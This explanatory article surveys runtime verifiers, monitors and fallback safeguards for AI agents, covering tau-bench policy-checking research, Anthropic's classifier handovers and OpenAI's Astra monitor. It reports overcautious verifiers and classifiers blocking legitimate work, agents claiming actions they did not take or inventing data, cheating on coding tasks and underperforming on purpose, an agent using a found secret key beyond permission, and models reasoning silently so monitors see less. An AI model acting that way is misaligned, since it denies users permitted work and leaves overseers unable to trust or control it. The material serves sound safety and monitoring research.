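Bhat and colleagues claimed "100% soundness" in an earlier version of their paper, which is possible only if the extracted facts are right. In the current version, 5 of about 12,000 facts extracted from maze traces were wrong and 15 were missing. The researchers found no errors in 14,587 tool calls or in 398 facts taken from customers' messages, but these customers were simulated, and real ones may write less clearly. When a fact is missing, the verdict is undecided and the model continues, so a violation could go undetected.

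The feedback influences the model. Bhat and colleagues replayed saved maze traces with and without the inserted explanations and measured the probability that the model assigned to the correct option. The first explanation raised that probability from 0.40 to 0.88. Later explanations had less effect, partly because the model was already more likely to be right by then.

### Is it better to check the steps or the answer?

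To measure what checking the steps adds, Bhat and colleagues also ran the same verifiers on the final answer only. They allowed each method up to four attempts with Qwen3-30B, an open reasoning model. Maze has multiple-choice questions about a path through a grid, such as the number of right turns, and SpatialMap has questions about the positions of places. In the programming task, the verifier tests whether the code compiles. Token counts are percentages of the number the model used without a verifier.

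| Task | Correct, no verifier | Correct, answer checked | Tokens | Correct, steps checked | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 95.0% | 99.5% | 106 | 99.5% | 69 |
| Maze | 88.5% | 88.8% | 100 | 97.9% | 133 |
| SpatialMap | 74.7% | 74.8% | 100 | 85.3% | 154 |
| Large logic puzzles | 79.2% | 97.4% | 145 | 99.5% | 117 |
| Programming in Lean | 56.1% | 64.0% | 216 | 76.5% | 226 |

The gap on Maze may not be strong evidence for checking steps. The model used no more tokens with the answer-only check than without a verifier, so the check almost never triggered another attempt. This is probably because the final answer is a single letter, which leaves rules about individual moves nothing to test. The same is true of SpatialMap, so both rows compare checking the steps with hardly checking at all.

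In the Game of 24, a program can test the final answer completely, and both methods reached the same accuracy. Checking the steps still saved tokens, because the software could stop generation as soon as the model produced a valid expression. The programming task is the best evidence for checking steps, which solved 12.5 percentage points more of the problems than the other method with roughly the same number of tokens.

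The maze verifier can also check every move and turn against the full grid, an advantage that a company's verifier would lack. A similar program could therefore solve the maze without a language model. The experiment shows that a model can use such feedback, but the shop has no program that can determine the right reply to every customer.

*interwhen* can also stop a model early without an external verifier, once the model has stated the same answer several times in a row. On Maze, stopping after two identical answers used 32% fewer tokens and left accuracy at 88.5%. But a repeated answer can still be wrong, and the researchers chose the number of repetitions using the test results.

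Some requirements concern only the result. *VeriCUA* (2026), a verifier for agents that operate computers and phones, follows the instruction that "if the end-state is right, the route does not matter". This is sensible for a task such as turning the screen brightness up to maximum. It would be wrong for a shop that must identify customers before changing their addresses, because the database looks the same whether or not the assistant identified the customer.

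In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for such hidden violations by testing GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on tau-bench's airline and shop tasks. Depending on the model and domain, between 27% and 78% of successes involved a violation. When only successes without a violation counted, no model completed more than 24% of tasks in all four attempts.

In those figures, Cao and colleagues counted forbidden actions and also cases in which the assistant misstated the policy, invented data, ignored a customer's preference or claimed to have done something it hadn't. GPT-5 judged the cases, so some of the verdicts are probably wrong. Even so, many of these failures would pass a check on tool calls, because the assistant made the right call but told the customer something false.

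### Proving that a verifier matches its specification

*interwhen* gives the policy and the list of tools to a language model, which writes a verifier for each rule and records which tool calls should trigger it. Generating the telecom verifiers cost about $2.

In one version of the system, the language model writes a specification, a function, and a proof in Lean for every rule. For refunds, the specification defines a valid destination, the function returns true or false for a particular refund, and the proof must show that the function returns true exactly when the specification is met. Lean checks the proof. If the check fails, the language model revises its work and tries again.

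Because of the proof, a person doesn't have to read the function and only has to compare each policy sentence with its specification, which is usually much shorter than the code. Bhat and colleagues made this comparison for all 20 rules in the telecom policy and found no mismatches.

People need to make this comparison because a proof can be valid even when the specification is wrong. One of Bhat and colleagues' formal examples allows a refund to the original payment method or a gift card. In the talk, Sharma leaves the gift card out of the rule. A verifier built from that shorter version could pass every proof and still block permitted refunds to gift cards. VeriGuard's proofs have the same limitation.

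The system did not solve more tasks with proved verifiers than with ordinary ones. On the telecom tasks, it solved 83.8% with Lean verifiers and 87.7% with Python verifiers that people had validated. Both versions also included checks that did not come from the policy, and these mattered more than the programming language.

### Requirements that the policy never stated

Bhat and colleagues ran the telecom tasks from tau²-bench in two modes. In solo mode, the assistant has all the customer's information from the start and carries out every step itself. In dual mode, it has to work with a simulated customer. They added three kinds of verifier in turn:

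- Policy verifiers come from the written policy.
- Trace rules come from watching the model attempt ten training tasks. When the benchmark enforced something that the policy omitted, the researchers added it to the policy and generated the verifiers again.
- Request checks come from the customer's request. A small model lists the actions that the request requires, and the system confirms before the end that the assistant has taken them.

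The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-30B solved.

| Verifiers | Solo mode | Dual mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.17 | 24.56 |
| Policy | 42.11 | 41.20 |
| Policy and trace rules | 71.10 | not reported |
| Policy, trace rules and request checks | 87.70 | 55.26 |
| Request checks alone | 38.67 | not reported |

In solo mode, success rose by 55.5 points. The policy verifiers contributed 9.9 of these, the trace rules 29.0 and the request checks 16.6, so about four-fifths of the gain came from requirements that were not in the policy. The exact split depends on the order in which the researchers added the verifiers, since the request checks raised success by only 6.5 points on their own. In dual mode, the policy verifiers accounted for just over half of the total gain.

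One trace rule covers a requirement missing from the written policy. The policy lets a customer add at most 2 GB of data, but the benchmark counts a task as solved only if the assistant adds exactly 2 GB. An assistant that adds 1 GB therefore follows the policy but fails the task. If the phone company wants 2 GB added every time, the ten training tasks exposed a gap in its policy that is useful to fix. Otherwise, the requirement is specific to the benchmark, and the new verifier mainly helps the assistant pass it.

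The second possibility can't be dismissed. Cao and colleagues found contradictory scoring in the older tau-bench, as well as tasks that didn't account for legitimate ways of helping the customer. Bhat and colleagues kept the ten training tasks separate from the test tasks, so the system had not learned the answers to the test questions. But both sets come from the same benchmark and probably share its conventions.

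The request checks don't raise that doubt about the policy, because they test whether the assistant has finished the task. A gate that can only stop the model couldn't enforce this kind of requirement. *interwhen* can send the model back to complete the missing action, although it may still abstain.

The same verifiers also helped commercial models. With all three kinds of verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 47.1% to 84.3% in solo mode and GPT-5.4 mini from 71.5% to 94.7%. Gains were much smaller on VitaBench, a set of travel-booking tasks where a language model judges the customer's preferences. Haiku improved from 17.0% to 23.0%, and the stronger GPT-5.4 from 55.0% to 57.7%.

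### Blocking forbidden calls without solving more tasks

A second Lean system gives a useful comparison because it enforces the policy and adds little else. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, formalised the parts of tau²-bench's airline, shop and telecom policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them by hand. The result was 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. LEANGUARD allows a call only if all four of these conditions hold:

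- at least one rule permits this kind of action;
- every requirement that applies is met;
- no prohibition applies;
- no rule failed to run because data was missing or malformed.

The last condition makes LEANGUARD stricter than *interwhen*. When a fact is missing, *interwhen* lets the model continue and LEANGUARD refuses the call.

Rules can refer to earlier events, such as whether the assistant has looked up the order in question, and can require the customer's consent. PolicyGuard has a language model read the conversation to look for consent, whereas LEANGUARD relies on a confirmation that the application records. Each confirmation covers one exact action and works once. Code can then check for consent without interpreting the conversation, but the application needs a way for customers to confirm outside the chat.

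Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's decisions match a separate logical definition of the policy language for every possible history of events. Lean checks this proof once, when it builds the policy. The guarantee depends on accurate records, on every important call passing through LEANGUARD, and on the reviewed rules being right.

Five Qwen models with between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters attempted the tasks. They made at least 33 calls that broke the formal rules and changed something without LEANGUARD, and none with it. LEANGUARD did not increase the share of tasks solved, which was 72.7% without checks, 68.9% when the model was told only that its call had been refused, and 70.9% when it was also given the broken rule and a hint. The researchers did not consider the difference between 72.7% and 70.9% significant.

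An LLM verifier given the whole policy flagged 9.7% of conversations without LEANGUARD and 6.5% with LEANGUARD and its hints. Some of the remaining flags probably concern requirements that the 45 rules leave out, though the verifier also makes mistakes. Incomplete coverage is a general problem for formal rules. Mondl and Maisel (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used language models to translate medical agents' instructions into Cedar, a language for access rules. The resulting rules covered substantially more of the text than earlier hand-written ones.

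LEANGUARD's results support the view that most of *interwhen*'s gains come from its trace rules and request checks. LEANGUARD has neither, and it prevented violations without raising the success rate. However, the two studies used different models and tasks, and Sankar and colleagues ran each task only once per setting.

Lean can sometimes also repair a refused call. Suppose an account has a budget of 100, has already spent 60, and the assistant proposes to spend another 70. If the task allows a smaller amount, Lean can search the permitted changes, suggest 40 and prove that the policy accepts it. In a replay of recorded refusals, this worked for 88 of the 252 calls refused because of an argument's value, and took a median of 2 milliseconds. The search does not yet run in the live system.

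### Vague policies block legitimate work

A language model that turns a policy into verifiers has to interpret vague sentences. AgentSafetyBench, another of Bhat and colleagues' tests, has a list of general failures to avoid rather than a detailed policy. These failures include ignoring potential risks and calling tools before getting the necessary information. A language model converted the list into specific rules about which tools to block, which to call first and which results to distrust. It was instructed not to obstruct genuine requests.

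| Verifiers | Safety score | Helpfulness, safe tasks | Helpfulness, unsafe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.75% | 98.24% | 72.32% |
| Policy | 58.34% | 95.38% | 64.74% |
| Policy and request | 72.31% | 89.26% | 59.20% |

The fall in the last column is desirable, because nobody can complete those tasks safely. The safety score rose by almost 24 points, but helpfulness on legitimate tasks, shown in the middle column, dropped by 9. Bhat and colleagues attribute the loss of helpfulness to the vague policy, which led the verifiers to err on the side of caution.

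A shop could avoid some of these false alarms by writing more precise requirements. "Check the details before acting" might lead a verifier to block almost anything, while "look up the order before issuing a refund" specifies which two calls to compare.

Precise rules can also block too much if nobody grants the necessary permissions. In another experiment, LEANGUARD ran with permission to read records but not to change them. Attacks using direct malicious requests succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom part was unaffected because its legitimate tasks didn't require changing records.

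### When feedback makes things worse

A false alarm from a gate deprives the user of a good answer. In *interwhen*, it can also damage the reasoning, because the model receives an explanation of an error it didn't make and may abandon a correct plan. Bhat and colleagues analysed this risk with a Markov model in which the trace is either compliant or not, and the chance of each next state depends only on the current one.

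Without a verifier, a compliant trace breaks a rule at the next step with probability δ, and a non-compliant one recovers by itself with probability γ. In the long run, traces leave compliance as often as they return to it. If q is the share of steps at which the trace complies, then qδ = (1 − q)γ, which gives

q = γ / (δ + γ).

With an error rate of 5% and a self-recovery rate of 2%, q is 0.02 / 0.07, or 29%. Even a small error rate does a lot of damage over a long task if the model rarely corrects its mistakes.

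Four more numbers describe a verifier and its feedback. β′ is the probability that it leaves a compliant trace alone, and β is the probability that it flags a violation. After a false alarm, the trace stays compliant with probability φ_safe. After a correct flag, the feedback repairs the trace with probability φ_fix. The chance of staying compliant becomes

a = β′(1 − δ) + (1 − β′)φ_safe,

and the chance of recovering becomes

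b = βφ_fix + (1 − β)γ.

Long-run compliance is now b / (1 − a + b). The table works this out for two invented verifiers.

| | No verifier | Good verifier | Poor verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves compliant traces alone (β′) | – | 0.98 | 0.7 |
| Flags violations (β) | – | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Trace survives a false alarm (φ_safe) | – | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Feedback repairs a violation (φ_fix) | – | 0.5 | 0.1 |
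| Chance of breaking a rule at each step (1 − a) | 5% | 5.1% | 15.5% |
| Chance of recovering at each step (b) | 2% | 40.4% | 4.4% |
| Compliant after 1 step | 95% | 94.9% | 84.5% |
| Compliant after 10 steps | 63% | 89% | 31% |
| Compliant in the long run | 29% | 89% | 22% |

The good verifier helps because the model recovers about twenty times as often, though it breaks rules at nearly the same rate. The poor verifier also improves recovery, but the model does worse with it than with no verifier because its false alarms triple the rate of new errors.

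Bhat and colleagues prove in their first theorem that, if γ is above zero, feedback maintains or improves long-run compliance exactly when b / (1 − a) is at least γ / δ. In this example γ / δ is 0.4, and b / (1 − a) is 7.9 for the good verifier and 0.28 for the poor one. Feedback from the poor verifier would leave long-run compliance unchanged if its false-alarm rate fell from 30% to about 17% per step. With no false alarms, it would raise compliance to 47% even while missing 70% of violations.

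The second theorem covers tasks of any length. It guarantees that feedback never lowers compliance if three conditions hold:

- A compliant trace is at least as likely to stay compliant as a non-compliant one is to recover unaided.
- Feedback on a real violation works at least as well as leaving the model alone.
- The verifier raises no false alarms, or a false alarm does no more harm than an ordinary step.

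The good verifier fails the third condition because a trace has a 90% chance of staying compliant after a false alarm, compared with 95% after an ordinary step. This is why compliance is slightly lower after one step, before the better recovery rate begins to help. Where false alarms are likely, Bhat and colleagues suggest softer wording, such as asking the model to consider a suggestion if appropriate. This could protect correct reasoning, but the model might also ignore justified corrections more often.

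The researchers measured these quantities for two telecom rules whose outcome they could read from the logs. Without *interwhen*, the model broke a rule with probability 0.45 per step and never recovered. With it, the verifiers made no errors, every correction worked, and compliance with the two rules rose from 62% to 100%. The formula gives a long-run figure of only 69% with *interwhen*, because it counts each violation as one bad step even when the model corrects it at the next step. Because the verifiers made no errors on these two rules, the test can't show how the system behaves when verdicts are unreliable, which is when the theorems predict harm.

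The formula also assumes that feedback has some chance of repairing any violation. Once a refund has gone to the wrong card, rolling back the trace doesn't return the money, so φ_fix is zero for that step.

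## What deployed systems do after a flag (2026)

After a verifier flags an answer, the operator has to decide what to do. A shop, for example, could refuse to answer the customer, let a different model answer, or halt its assistant and call an employee. The best choice depends partly on the consequences of each option if the flag is a false alarm.

| Response | What happens | What a false alarm costs |
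|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The user gets no answer | The whole answer |
| Replace | The user gets a prepared safe text | Most of the answer |
| Hand over | Another model answers | The difference in quality |
| Pause the text | A second check decides whether the reply continues | A short wait |
| Ask the user | The task waits until the user approves or ends it | The user's time, and a delay if the user is away |
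| Stop the task | The agent's work ends | The unfinished work |
| Alert staff | The work continues until someone intervenes | Staff time |

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that they considered too capable in some dangerous areas to offer without stronger safeguards. Anthropic hands most flagged requests to a weaker model. OpenAI added a monitor that can pause or stop an agent while it is working.

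### Handing a request to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user received a notice.

A handover makes false alarms cheaper, which changes where an operator should set the threshold. Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Letting the exchange through has an expected cost of pM, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Blocking is therefore the better choice when

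p > F / (F + M).

Suppose missing a harmful request does 1,000 units of harm and refusing a harmless one does 10. The operator should then block anything with a risk above about 1%. If the user gets a weaker model's answer instead of a refusal, and this does only 2 units of harm, the threshold falls to about 0.2%. An operator with a good fallback can therefore accept many more false alarms. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned the classifiers to be cautious and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them.

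Handing a flagged request to a weaker model helps only if that model can't do the same harm. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. A handover would not protect the shop in this way, because a small model can send a refund to the wrong card as easily as a large one.

Some flags lead to a refusal with no handover to another model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, lists five categories: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing models, requests for the model's private reasoning, and other harms. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for requests about private reasoning, so the developer has to change the prompt. An ordinary format rule can cause this kind of refusal, because the guide lists reasoning fields as a common trigger. The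 JSON object in Geng and colleagues' tests had such a field before the answer.

### Flags before and during a reply

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic's biology classifiers check for user requests in a restricted area and for harmful model output. Only the output check tests intermediate output in the sense used here. Either check can lead to a handover, but the user's experience depends on when the flag comes.

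If the flag comes before the model has produced any output, the fallback model writes the whole reply, and the user waits a little longer for the first words. Developers who build on Claude have to switch this handover on. Otherwise their software receives a refusal in the form of a successful response with no content. Software that checks only for error messages could then show the customer a blank reply.

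If the flag comes in the middle of a streamed reply, the user has already read part of it. The fallback model continues from that text, and a marker in the data shows where the change happened. The fallback model does not receive the first model's reasoning. When the application is not streaming, the API (the interface through which software calls the model) drops the partial text and the fallback model starts from the beginning.

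Developers who don't use a fallback should discard the partial reply. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, a refusal ends the current turn and leaves the session idle, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*.

After a flag causes a handover to the fallback model, the API usually sends further requests in the same conversation straight to that model for about an hour. This spares the developer from paying for attempts that the classifier would probably flag again. But a single false alarm can then leave the user with a weaker model for the rest of the conversation. If the fallback model is overloaded, the user gets the refusal instead.

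### Complaints about false alarms

At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no handover, but Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later explained that it had knowingly blocked almost all biology questions at first because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. The company had consulted experts, rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology handovers by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain symptoms. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

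After the 85% drop, only about 15 of every 100 earlier handovers remained. Either at least 85 of the original 100 were false alarms, or the new classifier misses some requests that the old one rightly caught. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally responds to harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no miss rate. Some of the remaining false alarms are intentional because, as a safety margin, the classifier is designed to flag some requests that are very likely harmless.

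Users also complained about interventions outside biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models. Perla's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. The article covered the September release of Fable 5.1, which was expected to reduce cybersecurity interventions per session by about 60% for some users. It also reports an 85% reduction for biology and medicine, which is probably the August improvement and not a further cut.

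In June, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, developers paid nothing for a request refused before any output. By September, they paid for such refusals in three categories: biology, building competing models, and private reasoning. Anthropic chose these because it had measured low volumes of false alarms in them and wanted to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Refusals for cyber harm and other harms remained free if they came before any output. This suggests that Anthropic was less sure of those verdicts, although the low volumes in the three paid categories could reflect few requests rather than a low rate of false alarms.

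### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with safeguards that gave users no notice. According to its system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards), the model would recognise requests aimed at developing frontier language models and make its help less effective. The software developer Willison (2026) describes a "huge outcry" over this policy. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic told Wired that it would make these safeguards visible, and apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff".

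Hiding the response to a flag is especially bad for users whose requests are harmless. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model is incapable of a better one or is withholding it, and so has no reason to ask another model or report a mistake. As a result, the operator hears about fewer of its false alarms. The main argument for secrecy is that it also keeps people with bad intentions from knowing that the model is withholding an answer.

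Flagged requests of this kind now produce a refusal that names the category. Anthropic's guide says harmless machine-learning work can trigger this refusal, and Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category.

### Pausing or stopping an agent

Handing over a single question is fairly simple, but an agent may be an hour into a task when it does something its user did not ask for. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a monitor for this situation. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the monitor covers all tool-using work in Astra's external deployment. OpenAI calls the computing required "significant" but gives no figure.

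OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the monitor reads the reasoning trace, the agent's actions, and the conversation's inputs and outputs. It looks for signs that the agent is going beyond the user's instructions, such as by deleting data or transferring sensitive files without permission. The response to a serious flag depends on the product.

| Where Astra is running | What follows a serious flag |
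|---|---|
| ChatGPT, or OpenAI's coding agent Codex | The task may pause so that the user can review it |
| Responses API, with a connected conversation | The task stops, and nobody can resume it |
| Responses API, with separate requests | The monitor can send an alert but can't pause the conversation |
| Chat Completions API | No flag, because OpenAI doesn't run this monitor there |

The requests in the third row have no persistent identifier that the monitor could use to connect them. OpenAI leaves out the Chat Completions API because the model can't reason and use tools there at the same time.

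Asking the user works well when the question is whether the user gave permission. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found the service's secret key and used it to read messages in Slack, a workplace chat program. The user is in the best position to decide whether that was acceptable, but may have to decide without a full explanation because OpenAI's privacy commitments sometimes prevent it from giving one. The monitor stays on if the task resumes.

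The monitor runs alongside the agent without holding up its calls, and OpenAI warns that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes. If an agent makes a tool call every 5 seconds and the monitor needs 20 seconds to reach a verdict, about four more calls can run before the agent stops. Holding every call for a verdict would add more than an hour to a task with 200 calls. The *interwhen* system avoids most of this delay by holding only calls that change something.

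### When a flag should interrupt the work

The monitor acts automatically only on potentially serious problems, and an OpenAI experiment shows why this limit matters. Astra used simulated tools to redo the last turn of 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to earlier models. A monitor rated each new turn from 0 to 4, where 3 means that a reasonable user would probably not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it.

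Only 34 turns, or about one in 1,600, reached level 3, but 13.6% were at level 1 or 2. Pausing for every flag would have interrupted about one turn in seven. Pausing only at level 3 or above makes interruptions rare, although they add up over a long job. If flags were independent, a 50-turn job would have about a 3% chance of at least one flag at level 3 or above.

These are flag rates, not error rates, because OpenAI does not report how many of the 34 were correct. Level 4 is for behaviour that is part of a broader harmful plan. Every level 4 flag so far has been a false alarm, except those from artificial tests.

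Inside the company, OpenAI relies more on people. Its internal monitoring covers all tool-using work by Astra, including training and testing, and assigns each problem a priority. A problem with the highest priority triggers a page to the security team, and staff can stop the work. An engineer can investigate before deciding, so a false alarm need not destroy hours of work, but the agent may continue until someone responds. A company with a few employees watching its agents could use the same approach, but few companies could have a person review every flag from millions of customers.

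The system card's account of OpenAI's safeguards gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate for the external monitor. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and work that seems unrelated to cybersecurity. Customers can't tell from this how often that will happen.

### Pausing the text for a second opinion

User review does not protect against misuse, because a user who wants help with a weapon would approve the agent's next step. OpenAI therefore has a separate monitor that can block replies about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

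In higher-risk uses, the system pauses a streamed reply if the model's activations suggest that harmful content may be coming. A second check then assesses whether the content is harmful, and the system blocks the reply if it is and resumes it if not. A false alarm from the activations therefore causes only a short delay, unless the second check is also wrong and the system blocks the whole answer.

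SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards in place on one set of requests that Astra should refuse and one set of harmless requests.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, of those it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Allowed, of the harmless requests | 99% | 95.3% |

Misses fell from 33.8% with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 17.1%, while false alarms on harmless questions rose from 1% to 4.7%. These results describe the whole system, not just the monitor, because SecureBio also counted replies in which the model itself avoided answering. Some misses may matter little, since SecureBio has noted that the answers a model gives vary in risk.

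### Can a monitor rely on the reasoning text?

OpenAI's monitor reads the reasoning trace because actions alone can be ambiguous. A highly destructive action is usually obvious from the tool call, but when a model does a task poorly, its actions may not show whether it tried and failed or underperformed on purpose. The trace can help distinguish the two if it reflects how the model reached its decision.

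To test this, OpenAI asked a second model questions about Astra's work and compared the answers with known facts. For example, the second model had to say whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer, or whether Astra had cheated on a coding task. It saw only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or both. Nobody told Astra to hide anything in these tests. The score, called g-mean², depends on both kinds of error. In its usual form it is

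(1 − miss rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate).

A monitor with a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 10% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because its false-alarm rate is 100%.

| What the monitor saw | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
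| Both | Lower at most lengths |

Monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than those that could see only actions. So the reasoning is worth checking, although it reveals less in Astra than in the previous model.

Most of the decline came from shorter traces, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed. Some were nearly or completely empty. In several tests, the gap almost disappeared when both models had written long traces of similar length, but it remained in others. In one set of health questions, for instance, the researchers' change to the question shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning seemed unrelated to the change.

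The better score for actions only partly reflects greater openness. In two tests, Astra's final answers mentioned the hint more often, but in two others the difference came mainly from the monitor's mistakes about GPT-5.6 Sol.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar trend across several companies' models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), it concluded that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers had expected.

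One of these properties is how much a model needs to write to solve a problem. The researchers gave models mathematics problems, allowed no written working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need for it. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reported that Astra could solve problems rated at about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 for earlier models. AISI's tests before Astra's release had given 30.9 minutes, and the institute warned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training. Even if the true figure is lower, a model that can solve harder problems without writing leaves a monitor with less to read.

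OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found in March 2026 that models had little control over what their reasoning shows. AISI has since found that models can increasingly control this when explicitly instructed to, but it has no figures on how often they do so in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful.

Models will probably keep getting harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect this, although they describe their measures as imperfect. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, they found that models that are better at predicting text, the goal of the first stage of training, are also better at reasoning without writing it down.

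How much this matters depends on the requirement. The shop's payment rule compares a refund with the order record, so the check works just as well if the reasoning trace is empty. There is no such record for a monitor that tries to judge why an agent did something, so an empty trace should count as missing evidence, not as a sign that nothing is wrong. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read activations instead of text. It has also said that it will not let monitoring decline further than a certain limit without new ways to show that its models behave well, but it has not specified the limit.
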